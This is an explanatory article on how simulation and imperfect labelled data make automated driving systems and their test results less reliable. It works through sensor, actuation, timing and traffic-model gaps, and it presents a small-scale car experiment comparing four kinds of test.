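# Sim-to-real gaps and imperfect training data in autonomous driving

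## How driving systems are trained and tested, and what the gap is

An automated driving system (ADS) is the set of sensors, software and controls that drives a car without a human driver. Much of the software consists of machine-learning models that learn from examples. Some examples are computer-generated scenes. Others are scenes that cars have recorded on real roads and that people or software have labelled, for instance by drawing a box around each pedestrian. Neither kind quite matches the roads on which the finished car will drive, because generated streets look and behave a little differently from real ones, and labels may be missing or in the wrong place. Developers also test systems in simulation before letting them into traffic, so a mismatch can make both the system and its test results less reliable.

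*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that can together perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis within a specific operational design domain (ODD). The task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The ODD is the set of conditions for which the maker designed the system, such as places, times of day, weather and types of road. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Robotaxis are at level 4. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) places the robotaxi service that Waymo opened in Austin in March 2025 at this level,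 and describes how Waymo began inside a fixed boundary and widened it as operating data came in. The ODD determines which driving conditions the training data must match. If a maker has approved a system only for dry city streets, the training data don't need to cover snowy mountain roads until the ODD is widened to include them.

### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a woman steps out from behind a parked van at dusk. A car with the classical design, which engineers call modular, responds using a chain of separate components. Cameras record her image, lidar (a laser scanner) measures the distance to points on her body, and radar measures her distance and speed. Localisation combines the sensor readings with a stored map to work out where the car is. Perception detects the woman in the sensor data, classifies her as a pedestrian and estimates her position and velocity. Prediction forecasts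 her path over the next several seconds, planning chooses a trajectory that lets her cross, and control converts that trajectory into braking and steering commands.

Nebot and Berrio Perez say this arrangement is easy to debug because engineers can inspect or replace one component at a time. Its weakness is in how the components work together. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers may tune a perception module to a detection score that has little to do with planning. Such a score can count missing a pedestrian on the far pavement the same as missing one in the lane, though only the miss in the lane makes the car drive wrongly.

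End-to-end systems address this by training the whole path from sensor input to driving action around the final driving behaviour. Early versions were a single neural network that turned camera images into steering commands. Today's systems are seldom that simple. Guan and colleagues stress that many influential ones keep internal structure, such as a bird's-eye view of the scene, a list of objects or a map of occupied space. In their account, these systems still count as end-to-end because their developers train the parts together to improve planning. They see UniAD, which organises detection, tracking, mapping and prediction around planning, as the turning point.

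What counts as a label depends on the system's architecture. A modular perception component learns from boxes and outlines, while an end-to-end system can learn from the path a human driver took through the scene. At least one end-to-end design, World4Drive, uses no perception annotations, but it still has a target to imitate. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that human drivers respond inconsistently in unusual situations, so a recorded path can be as unreliable a label as a badly drawn box.

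### What the data are for

Training works the same way whatever the source of the data. The model receives an input and produces an output, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that the output moves closer to the label. Developers treat the labels as ground truth, meaning the correct answers, even when they are wrong.

Recorded data need annotation before a detector can learn from them. The easiest kind to produce is a flat rectangle around each object in an image. Pixel masks, which assign every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian, take far more work, and three-dimensional boxes, which give an object's position, size and orientation, require skilled annotators and special tools. Fewer than 10% of the driving datasets surveyed in *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) offered all three kinds of annotation.

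Simulated data avoid this cost. Because the simulator places the pedestrian in the scene, it has her exact position and can label every pixel she covers. It can also stage a near-collision a thousand times without endangering anyone. One training method, Learning by Cheating, first trains a "teacher" model that has access to the true state of the scene, then trains a "student" model to reproduce the teacher's behavior from images alone. Only the student could run in a real car, where the true state isn't available.

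Large end-to-end models often learn first from recorded driving and then from simulation. In the two-stage process that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, the model first learns to copy human driving from fleet recordings. It is then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards wide safety margins and smooth driving. In this second stage, developers add simulated versions of events that rarely appear in the recordings, such as abrupt cut-ins and odd construction layouts.

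Testing uses the same kinds of data as training, but the same defect has different effects in each. A badly rendered pedestrian in the training set may make a model worse at detecting real pedestrians, while one in a test may cause a good model to fail or a poor one to pass. Annotation errors in training data lead a model to learn wrong answers, and in test data they cause correct answers to be scored as wrong.

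### Kinds of test

Road testing alone cannot establish whether an automated driving system (ADS) is safe. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a mapping of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) write that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show a fatality rate comparable to human drivers'. A software change can then require fresh evidence. Simulated tests are cheaper, and they can be repeated and run in parallel.

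The simplest computer test replays a recording of a human driving. The system proposes a path, and the tester measures how far it lies from the one the driver took. This is called an open-loop test because the proposal never moves the car. If the system steers 20 centimetres towards the kerb, the next frame still shows the view from the middle of the lane, where the human was. On a road, the next frame would show the kerb closer. Careful human drivers rarely recorded that view, so the system might steer even worse. Guan and colleagues regard this compounding of small errors as a central weakness of learning by imitation, and open-loop scores often miss it. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it receives next, so the tester can see the car drift. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes a general move from offline scores to closed-loop benchmarks,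 including CARLA, a driving simulator, and nuPlan, a planning benchmark.

Closed-loop tests differ in how much of the world is real. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared four arrangements on a small-scale car:

- In a software-in-the-loop test, the driving software runs against a simulator that supplies both the sensor data and the motion of the car.
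- In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a physical car moves while its driving software receives sensor data from a virtual scene.
- In a mixed-reality test, a physical car uses its real sensors, and the testers insert virtual objects into the sensor data.
- In a real-world test, on a closed track or a public road, the car, the sensor data and the obstacles are all real.

In the mixed-reality version, the simulator tracked the real car's position and rendered only the virtual obstacle from the car's viewpoint. The researchers laid this rendering over the live camera image. For the depth sensor, they compared the real and virtual distances at each pixel and kept the shorter, so that a virtual box hid whatever stood behind it.

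The names of the test types are less precise than they seem. Two teams may both report a vehicle-in-the-loop test when one simulated the sensors and the other simulated only the surrounding traffic. The 2026 mapping therefore records separately, for each study, whether the road, the other road users, the sensing, the localisation, the vehicle's motion and the onboard computer were real or simulated.

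Regulators accept simulation as part of the evidence. In its original 2022 wording, the European regulation allows approval to draw on simulation, track tests and road tests, but not on simulation alone, and the authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended it. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted similar global rules. Manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, and their virtual tools must meet credibility criteria, according to UN News in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Both sets of rules rely on someone being able to judge how far a simulated result holds on the road.

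### The gap in two distributions

Write x for what the sensors deliver, such as one camera image, and y for the correct description of it, such as "pedestrian, 14 metres ahead". The training data follow a joint probability distribution P_train(x, y), which gives the probability of each pairing of image and label. The roads within the ODD follow another, P_road(x, y), in which y is the answer that the car ought to give. Any joint distribution splits into two factors:

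P_train(x, y) = P_train(x) · P_train(y | x)

P_road(x, y) = P_road(x) · P_road(y | x)

P(x) describes which images occur and how often. P(y | x) gives the probability of each label for a given image. Training data can differ from real driving in either distribution, and the example of the woman behind the van shows both differences.

In the simulated version of her scene, the label is exact because her position comes straight from the simulator's memory. But the simulator only approximates the fabric of her coat, the grain of the camera sensor in low light and the glare of oncoming headlamps, for physical reasons that differ from sensor to sensor. The error is therefore in P(x), since the model is trained on correct labels for images that no real camera would take.

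In the recorded version, the image is real, including its glare and grain, but a person has to distinguish the woman from the van and may draw the box too wide, cut off her legs or miss her entirely. These errors are in P(y | x). If, as a made-up example, annotators mark the half-hidden pedestrian in 90 of every 100 such images, P_train(pedestrian | x) is 0.9 for these images, while on the road it is 1 because she is always there. A model that fitted its training data perfectly would report a pedestrian with 90% confidence because it would have learned the annotators' omissions too.

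This division is only approximate. Recorded images are real but may come in the wrong proportions, which is also a difference in P(x). For example, dusk scenes might make up one frame in ten thousand of the training set but one in a hundred of a taxi's evening shift. A simulator will label a pedestrian completely hidden by a van, and whether a model should report someone its camera cannot see depends on the labelling rule.

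Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in a system's training data and those it meets in use, either in how often they occur or in what the right answer is. It can happen without a simulator, as when developers train a model on recordings from a sunny city and then run it in fog. The simulation gap is a narrower term for the difference between what a simulated scene or test produces and what its real counterpart does.

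For closed-loop tests the two distributions do not suffice, because the images that a car meets depend on how it has driven so far. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, supply the missing part. They describe an environment by two rules: a transition rule T, which says how the state of the world changes after an action, and an observation rule O, which says what the sensors report in a given state s. Simulation and reality can differ in both. For the sensors, the gap is

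G_perc = E[ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

where D is a measure of how different two distributions are and E averages over the states that occur in reality. The gap in dynamics has the same form, with T in place of O. Aljalbout and colleagues keep these differences between environments apart from the performance gap, which concerns one particular driving policy π:

G_perf(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

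Here J is the policy's expected total score. A system that ignores clothing texture will score the same whether the simulator renders coats well or badly, so performance can be similar in two very different environments.

### Neighbouring terms

Researchers use several terms related to the simulation gap inconsistently, according to the 2026 mapping. Fidelity is how accurately a model represents selected properties of its original. For example, a simulator may have high fidelity in braking distance but low fidelity in headlamp glare. Realism is resemblance more broadly. A generated street can look convincing even if its crossings, traffic and lighting don't match any place where the car will drive.

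Robustness is a property of the driving system and describes how steady its behaviour stays under disturbance. An ADS that copes with artificial noise in simulated images is robust to that noise, but real rain may affect it differently. Simulator randomness means that the same simulated test can give different outcomes on different runs. If a car hits the virtual pedestrian in three runs out of ten, testers learn very little from comparing one run with one drive on a track. They have to repeat both before they can attribute a difference to the sim-to-real gap.

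### False confidence and false alarms

A simulation can mislead engineers in two ways. When it is easier than real driving, the system passes in simulation but fails in traffic, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence. When it contains difficulties that real roads lack, the system fails a test that it would have passed in reality. These false alarms lead engineers to try to fix the driving system when the fault is in the simulator.

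An average score can hide both missed failures and false ones. Suppose a developer runs the same 100 scenarios in simulation and on a track, and the car fails 10 in each setting. The failure rates agree, and if J is the share of scenarios passed, the performance gap is zero. But if only four scenarios fail in both settings, the simulation has missed six real failures and produced six that did not occur on the track. Anyone who wants to rely on simulation results has to compare them with track results scenario by scenario.

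The two errors also come to light differently. Engineers who investigate a false alarm will try to reproduce the failure on a track but will be unable to. They have no reason to look for a missed failure, so unless a physical test happens to include the same situation, it goes unnoticed until it occurs in traffic. The last chance to catch it in time is then the run-time monitor, a component that checks during driving whether the system's inputs and outputs can still be trusted.

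## Where simulation differs from the road

A simulated test can pass a bad driving system or fail a good one, depending on what the simulator gets wrong. It may inaccurately model the sensor readings, the car's motion or the time its computers take. It may also make other road users behave unrealistically, or omit things found on real streets.

### Cameras

The simplest simulated camera is a pinhole. Light from each point in the scene travels in a straight line to one pixel, and all pixels record at the same instant. Aljalbout and colleagues list effects that this model omits, including lens flare, the coloured fringes that lenses produce at edges, and rolling shutter. A camera with a rolling shutter reads its image row by row. If that takes 20 milliseconds, a car carrying the camera at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) moves 40 centimetres between the first row and the last, so a lamp post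 beside the road appears to lean in the image.

Exposure matters more at dusk. If a woman in a dark coat steps out from behind a van, the camera either keeps its shutter open longer, which blurs her legs, or amplifies a weak signal, which adds grain. When headlamps come into view, the camera shortens the exposure, and her coat becomes hard to distinguish from the background. A simulator that renders every frame at an ideal brightness doesn't reproduce these effects.

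Even changing the camera creates a gap. In *Sim2Real Diffusion*, Samak, Samak and colleagues (2025) trained a small car on simulated images from one camera model, then drove it with a different real camera. They attribute the mismatch to differences in grain, exposure, resolution and field of view. An object straight ahead looks about 1.7 times smaller through a 90-degree lens than through a 60-degree lens with the same number of pixels, so a model that learned to judge distance from size with the 60-degree lens will place the object too far away when using the 90-degree one.

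Many simulators add random noise to make up for such omissions, usually Gaussian noise with a fixed variance. Aljalbout and colleagues object that real noise depends on temperature, motion, light and surface, and that errors in successive frames resemble each other. The resemblance matters because tracking software averages over frames. If each of n measurements has an error of typical size σ, and r is the correlation between any two of them, the average has an error of

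σ_avg = σ · √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

If a tracker averages ten frames, each with a position error of 30 centimetres, the averaged error is about 9 centimetres when the noise is independent (r = 0) and about 22 centimetres when the errors in every pair of frames have a correlation of r = 0.5. If errors on the road are correlated this strongly, a tracker tested on independent noise will look more than twice as precise as it will be on the road.

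### Lidar and radar

A lidar sends out a pulse of light and calculates distance by multiplying half the pulse's round-trip time by the speed of light. As *End-to-end sensor modeling for LiDAR Point Cloud* (2019) explains, the lidar's processing unit also applies thresholds to separate real echoes from noise. A basic simulator measures the length of a straight line from the sensor to the first surface in its path, without simulating a pulse, so every line that meets an object yields a point.

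On the road, the strength of the echo depends on the material, the angle at which the beam strikes it and the distance, which *Learning to Simulate Realistic LiDARs* (2022) gives as the reason why accurate modelling is hard. For a matt surface that fills the beam, the received power P follows roughly

P ∝ ρ · cos θ · e^(−2αR) / R²

where ρ is the reflectance of the surface, θ the angle between the beam and the perpendicular to the surface, R the distance and α the rate at which the air weakens the light. A black car door at a shallow angle has a small ρ and a small cos θ, so its echo may fall below the threshold. A smooth wet surface may act as a mirror and send the pulse away from the sensor. Either way the point is missing, and a detector that has trained on complete simulated outlines meets a car with holes in it.

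Fog raises α. The factor of 2 accounts for the light crossing the fog twice. If the air removes about 1% of the light per metre, the echo from an object 50 metres away drops to 37% of its strength in clear air, and from 100 metres to 14%. Droplets near the sensor also reflect light, which can create false points in empty air. Rain also weakens echoes and creates false points, but less evenly, and water on the sensor's cover weakens every pulse. A simulator that only shortens the lidar's range in bad weather reproduces the lost points but not the false ones.

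A real beam also widens as it travels. A beam that spreads by 3 milliradians is 15 centimetres wide at 50 metres, so part of it can hit the edge of the van and the rest can hit the woman behind. The lidar then receives two echoes from one pulse, whereas the simulated line gives a single point. *Physical LiDAR Simulation in Real-Time Engine* (2022) leaves weather, beam spread and multiple echoes to future versions of its simulator.

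Radar poses a different difficulty because crash barriers and smooth walls behave much like mirrors at its wavelength of a few millimetres. If a car is 40 metres straight ahead and a barrier runs 3 metres to one side, some of the signal travels out and back by way of the barrier. The radar calculates position from travel time and direction of arrival, so it reports a second car beyond the barrier, 6 metres to the side of the real one and 40.4 metres away. Reflections off the road can also cancel the direct signal, which makes a real car harder to detect at certain distances. A simulator that models only the direct path leaves out both effects.

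The same kind of reflection degrades satellite positioning between tall buildings. Researchers have given this problem little attention. Lambertenghi and colleagues classified none of the 235 studies they reviewed as mainly about the gap in localisation, compared with 56 on camera perception, 23 on lidar and 10 on radar.

### Tyres, brakes and hidden controllers

When a car brakes as hard as its tyres allow, friction supplies a force of μmg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, m the mass of the car and g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). To stop, the car has to lose its kinetic energy, ½mv², to this force over the stopping distance d. The mass cancels, which leaves

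d = v² / (2μg)

At 20 m/s with μ = 0.8, a plausible value for dry asphalt, the car needs about 25 metres to stop. With μ = 0.5, as on a wet or worn surface, it needs about 41. If the simulator assumes 0.8 and the driving system brakes as late as that value allows, the simulated car stops just short of the woman, but the real car on the wet road hits her at about 12 m/s. If the simulator assumes 0.5 and the real value is 0.8, the test reports a collision that would not happen.

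Engineers cannot look up the right μ because it varies along the road with water, leaves and grit, and changes as the tyre wears, warms up or starts to slide. Aljalbout and colleagues write that simulators typically ignore such variation or replace it with Gaussian noise. This noise averages out over a long stop, but a wet patch can lower μ for the entire stop.

If the real brakes respond 150 milliseconds later than the simulated ones, a car moving at 20 m/s travels a further 20 × 0.15 = 3 metres before it starts to slow. A car that would otherwise have stopped just in time would still be moving at almost 7 m/s when it reached the woman.

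Most simulators omit actuator delays because, according to Aljalbout and colleagues, they assume actuators carry out commands instantly and in proportion. Real brakes take time to build up force. At 20 metres per second, if the force grows steadily over 0.3 seconds, the stopping distance increases by about 3 metres, the same as if the car hadn't braked for the first 150 milliseconds. Real steering gear also has play and a limit on how fast it can turn.

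Another controller, running the supplier's own firmware, usually sits between the driving software and the actuator. It may smooth a command, cap it or limit how quickly it can change. The supplier often gives outsiders no access to the code, so engineers may have to infer from the car's response that such a filter exists before they can model it. Some delays are too short to be worth modelling, such as the few hundred microseconds added by power electronics, in which a car at 20 m/s moves about a centimetre.

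### Computing time and scheduling

A simulator can stop its clock until the driving software has produced an answer, so delays of 50 and 500 milliseconds have the same effect on the result. On the road, a car moving at 20 m/s covers 1 metre during the shorter delay and 10 metres during the longer one. Humnabadkar and colleagues give delays of half a second to two seconds for CarLLaVA, a 2024 driving system built on a vision-language model. At the same speed, the car would travel 10 to 40 metres in that time, compared with 2 to 4 metres for the 100 to 200 milliseconds that they consider safe.

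Adding a fixed delay to the simulator helps only partly. The programs in a car share processors, and a scheduler decides which runs first. Perception might almost always finish in 60 milliseconds but take 200 when another task delays it, and a fixed 60-millisecond delay would never reproduce the slower case. The sensors also capture data at different times. If a camera image is 50 milliseconds older than the lidar scan it is paired with, a car crossing at 15 m/s has moved 75 centimetres between the two, and the software may report two cars.

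Lambertenghi and colleagues found only two studies that modelled computing time. One fitted its delays to measurements on a real processor, and the other inserted them artificially. Leaving out the delay can change a test's result when the car has barely enough room to stop. If the woman steps out 28 metres ahead on a dry road, a car without delay stops with 2.5 metres to spare, while one with a delay of 150 milliseconds hits her. If she steps out 40 metres ahead, both cars stop in time.

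### Replayed, rule-based and learned traffic

The easiest way to simulate traffic is to replay a recording, with every other car following its recorded path. This is almost a perfect copy of real traffic as long as the tested car drives like the car it replaces. Once the tested car deviates, the other cars still move in response to what the original car did.

This error can make the ADS look either less safe or safer than it is. Suppose the human in the recording drove past the van at a steady speed with another car close behind. The ADS is more cautious and brakes. The replayed car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the ADS vehicle. A real driver would have slowed down, so the collision is a false alarm. Now suppose a driver in the next lane slowed to let the human merge. The ADS merges later and more abruptly, but the replayed driver still slows as recorded and opens the gap. A real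 driver might have closed it, so the test gives false confidence in the ADS.

In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the tested car leaves its recorded path. They built 2,636 scenarios in which the car turns a different way, shifts sideways or changes speed. With replayed traffic, 83.46% of these ended in at least one collision with the tested car. They chose scenarios in which other drivers would need to react, so the figure does not describe an average test drive, but it does show that replay works poorly in the situations where engineers most need a closed-loop test.

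Rule-based traffic reacts, though narrowly. The usual rule is the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration a from its speed v, its preferred speed v₀ and the gap s to the vehicle ahead:

a = a_max · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

a_max is the car's greatest acceleration, and s* is the gap the driver wants, which grows with the car's speed and with how quickly it is closing on the car ahead. The formula has no term for a car signalling from the next lane or a person on the kerb. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, accept that such rules capture important features of aggregate traffic. The rules do not adequately capture the differences between individual drivers, which an ADS has to deal with.

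In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared rule-based traffic with traffic driven by a model trained on recordings. The rule-based cars never left the road and seldom hit one another, but they collided with the tested car more often than cars replayed from recordings did (2.33% against 1.53%). The recorded human drive scored 94.25 out of 100 among the model-driven cars and 75.86 among the rule-based ones, although the human's driving was the same in both. Much of the drop probably arises because the rule-based cars no longer did what the human had been responding to.

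This makes planner scores harder to interpret. In *CaRL* (2025), planners trained by imitation scored 85 to 90 in replayed traffic but had difficulty adapting to rule-based traffic, while PDM-Closed scored above 92 in both. PDM-Closed extends the Intelligent Driver Model, so some of its success may come from sharing assumptions with the simulated traffic around it.

Simulated pedestrians and cyclists are usually even less responsive to the car. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduced the nuPlan benchmark, explains that the benchmark replays their recorded movements because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. The woman behind the van would therefore walk on at her recorded pace whatever the car did.

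Learned traffic comes closer to human behaviour because it imitates recorded drivers. The traffic model in *Driving is a Game* (2025) builds each car's path from a vocabulary of 1,024 short movements, much as a language model builds a sentence. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so small mistakes accumulate until cars drift off the road or into each other. Peng and colleagues limit this by using the model to control only the cars most likely to interact with the tested one. The other cars follow the recording, so they cannot react.

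A learned model can also score well for realism without reacting well. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a popular benchmark, the model controls all the cars, including the one that stands in for the ADS, and is scored on how closely the driving matches recordings. In a real test the model would control only one of two cars about to collide, but Zhang and colleagues point out that in the benchmark it can steer both out of the collision.

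When planners are being trained rather than tested, reactive and replayed traffic each have advantages. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that planners trained among reactive cars did over 23% better on collisions in the first second of a simulated drive. Planners trained among replayed cars did better between the fourth and sixth seconds, especially if they replanned every half second. Training on an even mixture of reactive and replayed cars gave the most robust results, perhaps because replayed cars stay on paths that a human once drove.

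### Appearance and content

*LiDARsim* (2020) attributed the gap between simulated and real lidar to artist-built scenes with too little variety and to physics that ignored reflectivity and the angle of the beam. A simulated street contains only what somebody has put there, so limited variety causes a content gap, in which the scene has the wrong objects, layout or behaviour, or has them in the wrong proportions. The faulty physics causes an appearance gap, in which the scene is right but the sensor readings are wrong.

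The small car built by Samak and colleagues encountered differences in both the camera images and the track itself. The simulated track was a black figure of eight with white markings, on a green vinyl mat surrounded by white boxes. For the real track, the researchers laid black tissues in an irregular shape on a creased green tablecloth and surrounded them with brown cardboard boxes. Adding grain to the simulated images would have made them more like the real camera's, but the track would still have had the wrong shape.

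Content errors are easier to overlook because the picture may be flawless. A simulated street can have perfect light and shadow but lack a mattress in the carriageway or an old lane marking that shows through beside the new one. These are rare, so recordings often lack them too. Other objects are present but simplified. Simulators check for collisions using coarse shapes such as boxes, and if the box round a parked van leaves out its mirrors, the test will not record a collision when a car clips one.

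### Approximations for speed and missing measurements

Some of these errors exist because the correct calculation would take too long. A simulator moves the car forward in small time steps, and the simplest method assumes that speed stays constant within each step. For a braking car, this overstates the stopping distance by half the distance the car would travel in one step at its initial speed. At 20 m/s, steps of 50 milliseconds produce an error of 50 centimetres. Steps of 5 milliseconds reduce the error to 5 centimetres but require ten times as many calculations. The pinhole camera, the single lidar line and the box-shaped van are also simplifications that save computing time, and faster computers make them less necessary.

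More computing power can't make up for missing measurements. *GAN-Based LiDAR Intensity Simulation* (2023) describes an attempt to use a neural network to predict the strength of lidar echoes from camera images. Some materials look identical to a camera but different to a lidar, so their echo strength has to be measured with a lidar. The friction of a particular bend on a particular morning and the behaviour of a supplier's firmware also have to be measured. *Physical LiDAR Simulation in Real-Time Engine* lacks material data as well as some optical effects, because its library has too few man-made materials for a varied street.

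### Small errors in a closed loop

Errors that are harmless individually can cause a failure together. Suppose a woman steps out 35 metres ahead of a car doing 20 m/s. In simulation, with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.8, the car stops after 25.5 metres. On the road, weak lidar echoes delay her detection by two scans at ten scans a second, which adds 4 metres. The brakes respond 150 milliseconds late, which adds 3 metres, and μ is only 0.7, which adds 3.6. Any one of these errors would leave more than 5 metres to spare, but together they raise the stopping distance to 36.1 metres, and the car hits her at about 4 m/s.

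In steering, the errors also feed back. Suppose that a car corrects its offset z from the lane centre at a rate proportional to the offset it last measured, and that the measurement takes effect after a delay τ:

z′(t) = −k · z(t − τ)

If kτ is below about 0.37, the car returns smoothly to the centre. Above that it overshoots and weaves before settling, and above about 1.57 the swings grow. With k = 1.5 per second, neither an actuator delay of 150 milliseconds nor a computing delay of 200 milliseconds makes the car weave on its own, but together they raise kτ to 0.53, and the car weaves. Each swing changes what the cameras see and where the car is relative to neighbouring drivers, so the car encounters faults in the simulated sensors and traffic that it would not have encountered if it had driven steadily.

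Errors can also cancel, which makes a simulator look more accurate than it is. Suppose the real car has a friction coefficient of μ = 0.8 and a brake delay of 150 milliseconds. Engineers who do not know about the delay adjust the simulator's friction until its stopping distance at 20 m/s matches the distance measured on the track, and arrive at μ = 0.716.

| Initial speed | Real stopping distance | Simulated stopping distance |
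|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 7.9 m | 7.1 m |
| 20 m/s | 28.5 m | 28.5 m |
| 30 m/s | 61.8 m | 64.1 m |

The simulated and real stopping distances match only at 20 m/s, because the distance added by a delay grows in proportion to speed, while the distance added by low friction grows with the square of speed. Below 20 m/s the simulated stops are too short, and above it they are too long. If the engineers later measure the friction and enter the correct value of 0.8, but still leave out the delay, the simulated stop at 20 m/s shrinks to 25.5 metres and the prediction gets worse.

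## How large the simulation gap is when it is measured

Engineers who tune a simulator until it matches one track result cannot be sure that it will match the next. To find out, researchers run matched experiments. The same driving software attempts the same scenario in simulation and on a real road or track, with the same layout, obstacles and starting position. The researchers can then compare the two at four points:

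- For sensor output, they place the real and the virtual camera at the same spot and compare the images. A common score, structural similarity (SSIM), compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images.
- For vehicle motion, they send both cars the same throttle, steering and brake commands and compare distances, speeds and turning circles.
- For driving behaviour, they let the software drive and compare the paths. The Fréchet distance between two paths is the length of the shortest lead that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other, from start to finish, without either turning back.
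- For the test verdict, they check whether the car passes or fails in both settings.

A simulator that closely matches reality at one stage of a test may not match it at the next. If it renders a woman behind a van perfectly but its virtual brakes respond too soon, the car may pass the simulated test and fail the real one.

*Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026) presents a study of two neural networks that make simulated images look real. The usual image-quality scores did not consistently match how the driving software behaved on the altered images. Scores tuned separately for vehicle detection and for lane keeping matched its behavior better.

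Errors on recorded data have a similar weakness. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested how well such errors predict success once the system is driving. In simulation, an error weighted by the model's uncertainty was the best predictor overall. On longer real-world routes, the weighted error still predicted the success rate best, but a plain error predicted the driving score better.

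### A model car in four kinds of test

Lambertenghi and colleagues made the comparison at all four points in their 2025 experiment. Their small-scale car drove round indoor tracks a few metres across while infrared cameras recorded its position to within a millimetre. A virtual copy of the car drove in virtual copies of the rooms, whose floors were textured with photographs of the real ones.

The car ran two driving systems. The end-to-end one was a single neural network trained on nearly 180,000 camera images from 50 real laps. The modular one grouped the points from a depth sensor into obstacles, planned a path around them and followed it.

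In the easy scenario, two obstacles stood on straight stretches. In the hard one, the first stood on a bend and the second just after it. The third scenario took place in another room, with a different floor, narrower lane markings and a cluttered background that was not in the network's training data. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

| System and scenario | Real track | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
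|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

For the end-to-end system, pure simulation produced five false alarms in the hard scenario but was too optimistic in the new room. No single correction, such as treating every simulated result as too pessimistic, would have fixed both errors.

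The paths differed, as did the verdicts. In the hard scenario, the Fréchet distance between the end-to-end system's simulated and real paths was 3.25 metres, on a track about 4 metres square. The distance between its mixed-reality and real paths was 0.30 metres. For the modular system, the distances from the real path were 1.37 metres in simulation and 0.84 metres in mixed reality.

Where the car failed matters as well as how often. In the vehicle-in-the-loop test, the modular system hit a different obstacle and left the track at a different place than it did on the real track, so an engineer studying those two failures would have looked at the wrong part of the course. In mixed reality, the collisions happened at the same spot as on the real track.

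The samples are small. If the modular system's true failure rate were the same in simulation as on the track, a split at least as uneven as 0 of 8 against 4 of 8 would still occur about 8% of the time. The corresponding chance for the end-to-end system's split, 5 of 5 against 0 of 5, is below 1%.

### Perception mattered more than actuation

Lambertenghi and colleagues also measured the gap in vehicle motion by replaying identical commands on the simulated and real cars. With the same throttle, the simulated car travelled 30% further (0.87 metres more than the real car's 2.87). They also report that its average speed was 0.43 m/s lower, which seems inconsistent with the longer distance. The simulated car's turning radius was 45% too small on left turns and 14% too small on right turns. The error may be smaller on right turns because the simulator's makers had used those to calibrate it. The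 simulated car's braking distance was 12% too short.

In the vehicle-in-the-loop test, most of these errors almost disappeared, as expected, because the physical car carried out the commands. But its braking distance was 5 centimetres longer than the 18 centimetres measured in the real-world test.

In scenes with obstacles, fully simulated camera images scored only 0.21 for structural similarity to the real ones, while mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The mixed-reality score is higher partly because most of each image is the real camera picture. The simulated depth sensor had a mean error of about 10 centimetres, compared with less than 4 centimetres in mixed reality.

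To see which gap caused the failures, the researchers switched off the modular system's perception, gave its planner the exact obstacle positions, and repeated the hard scenario. The car then completed all eight runs on the real track and all eight in simulation, and the distance between real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The planner and the simulated motion had been good enough. The real depth sensor had been detecting obstacles too late, and this problem had not appeared in simulation because the virtual sensor was cleaner.

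Testers cannot insert obstacle positions into an end-to-end network, but comparing the test types leads to the same conclusion. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing replaced the simulated motion of software-in-the-loop testing with real motion but kept the simulated images, and the network still failed every run of the hard scenario. It passed every run when mixed reality replaced most of the simulated image with a real one.

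It is uncertain how far this carries over to full-size vehicles. The model car approached its braking point at about 0.4 m/s, so a 12% error in braking distance was 2 centimetres. For a car braking from 20 m/s on a dry road, the same percentage error would be 3 metres. Actuation errors were unlikely to cause a collision in the laboratory, but they may matter far more at road speed.

The model car also lacks a real car's suspension and mass distribution, and it drove without other traffic. Its driving software ran on a desktop workstation in every test, so the experiment could not reveal a gap in computing time. The simulator's plain graphics, however, may have exaggerated the perception gap. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators, but to a different degree.

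### A full-size car in traffic

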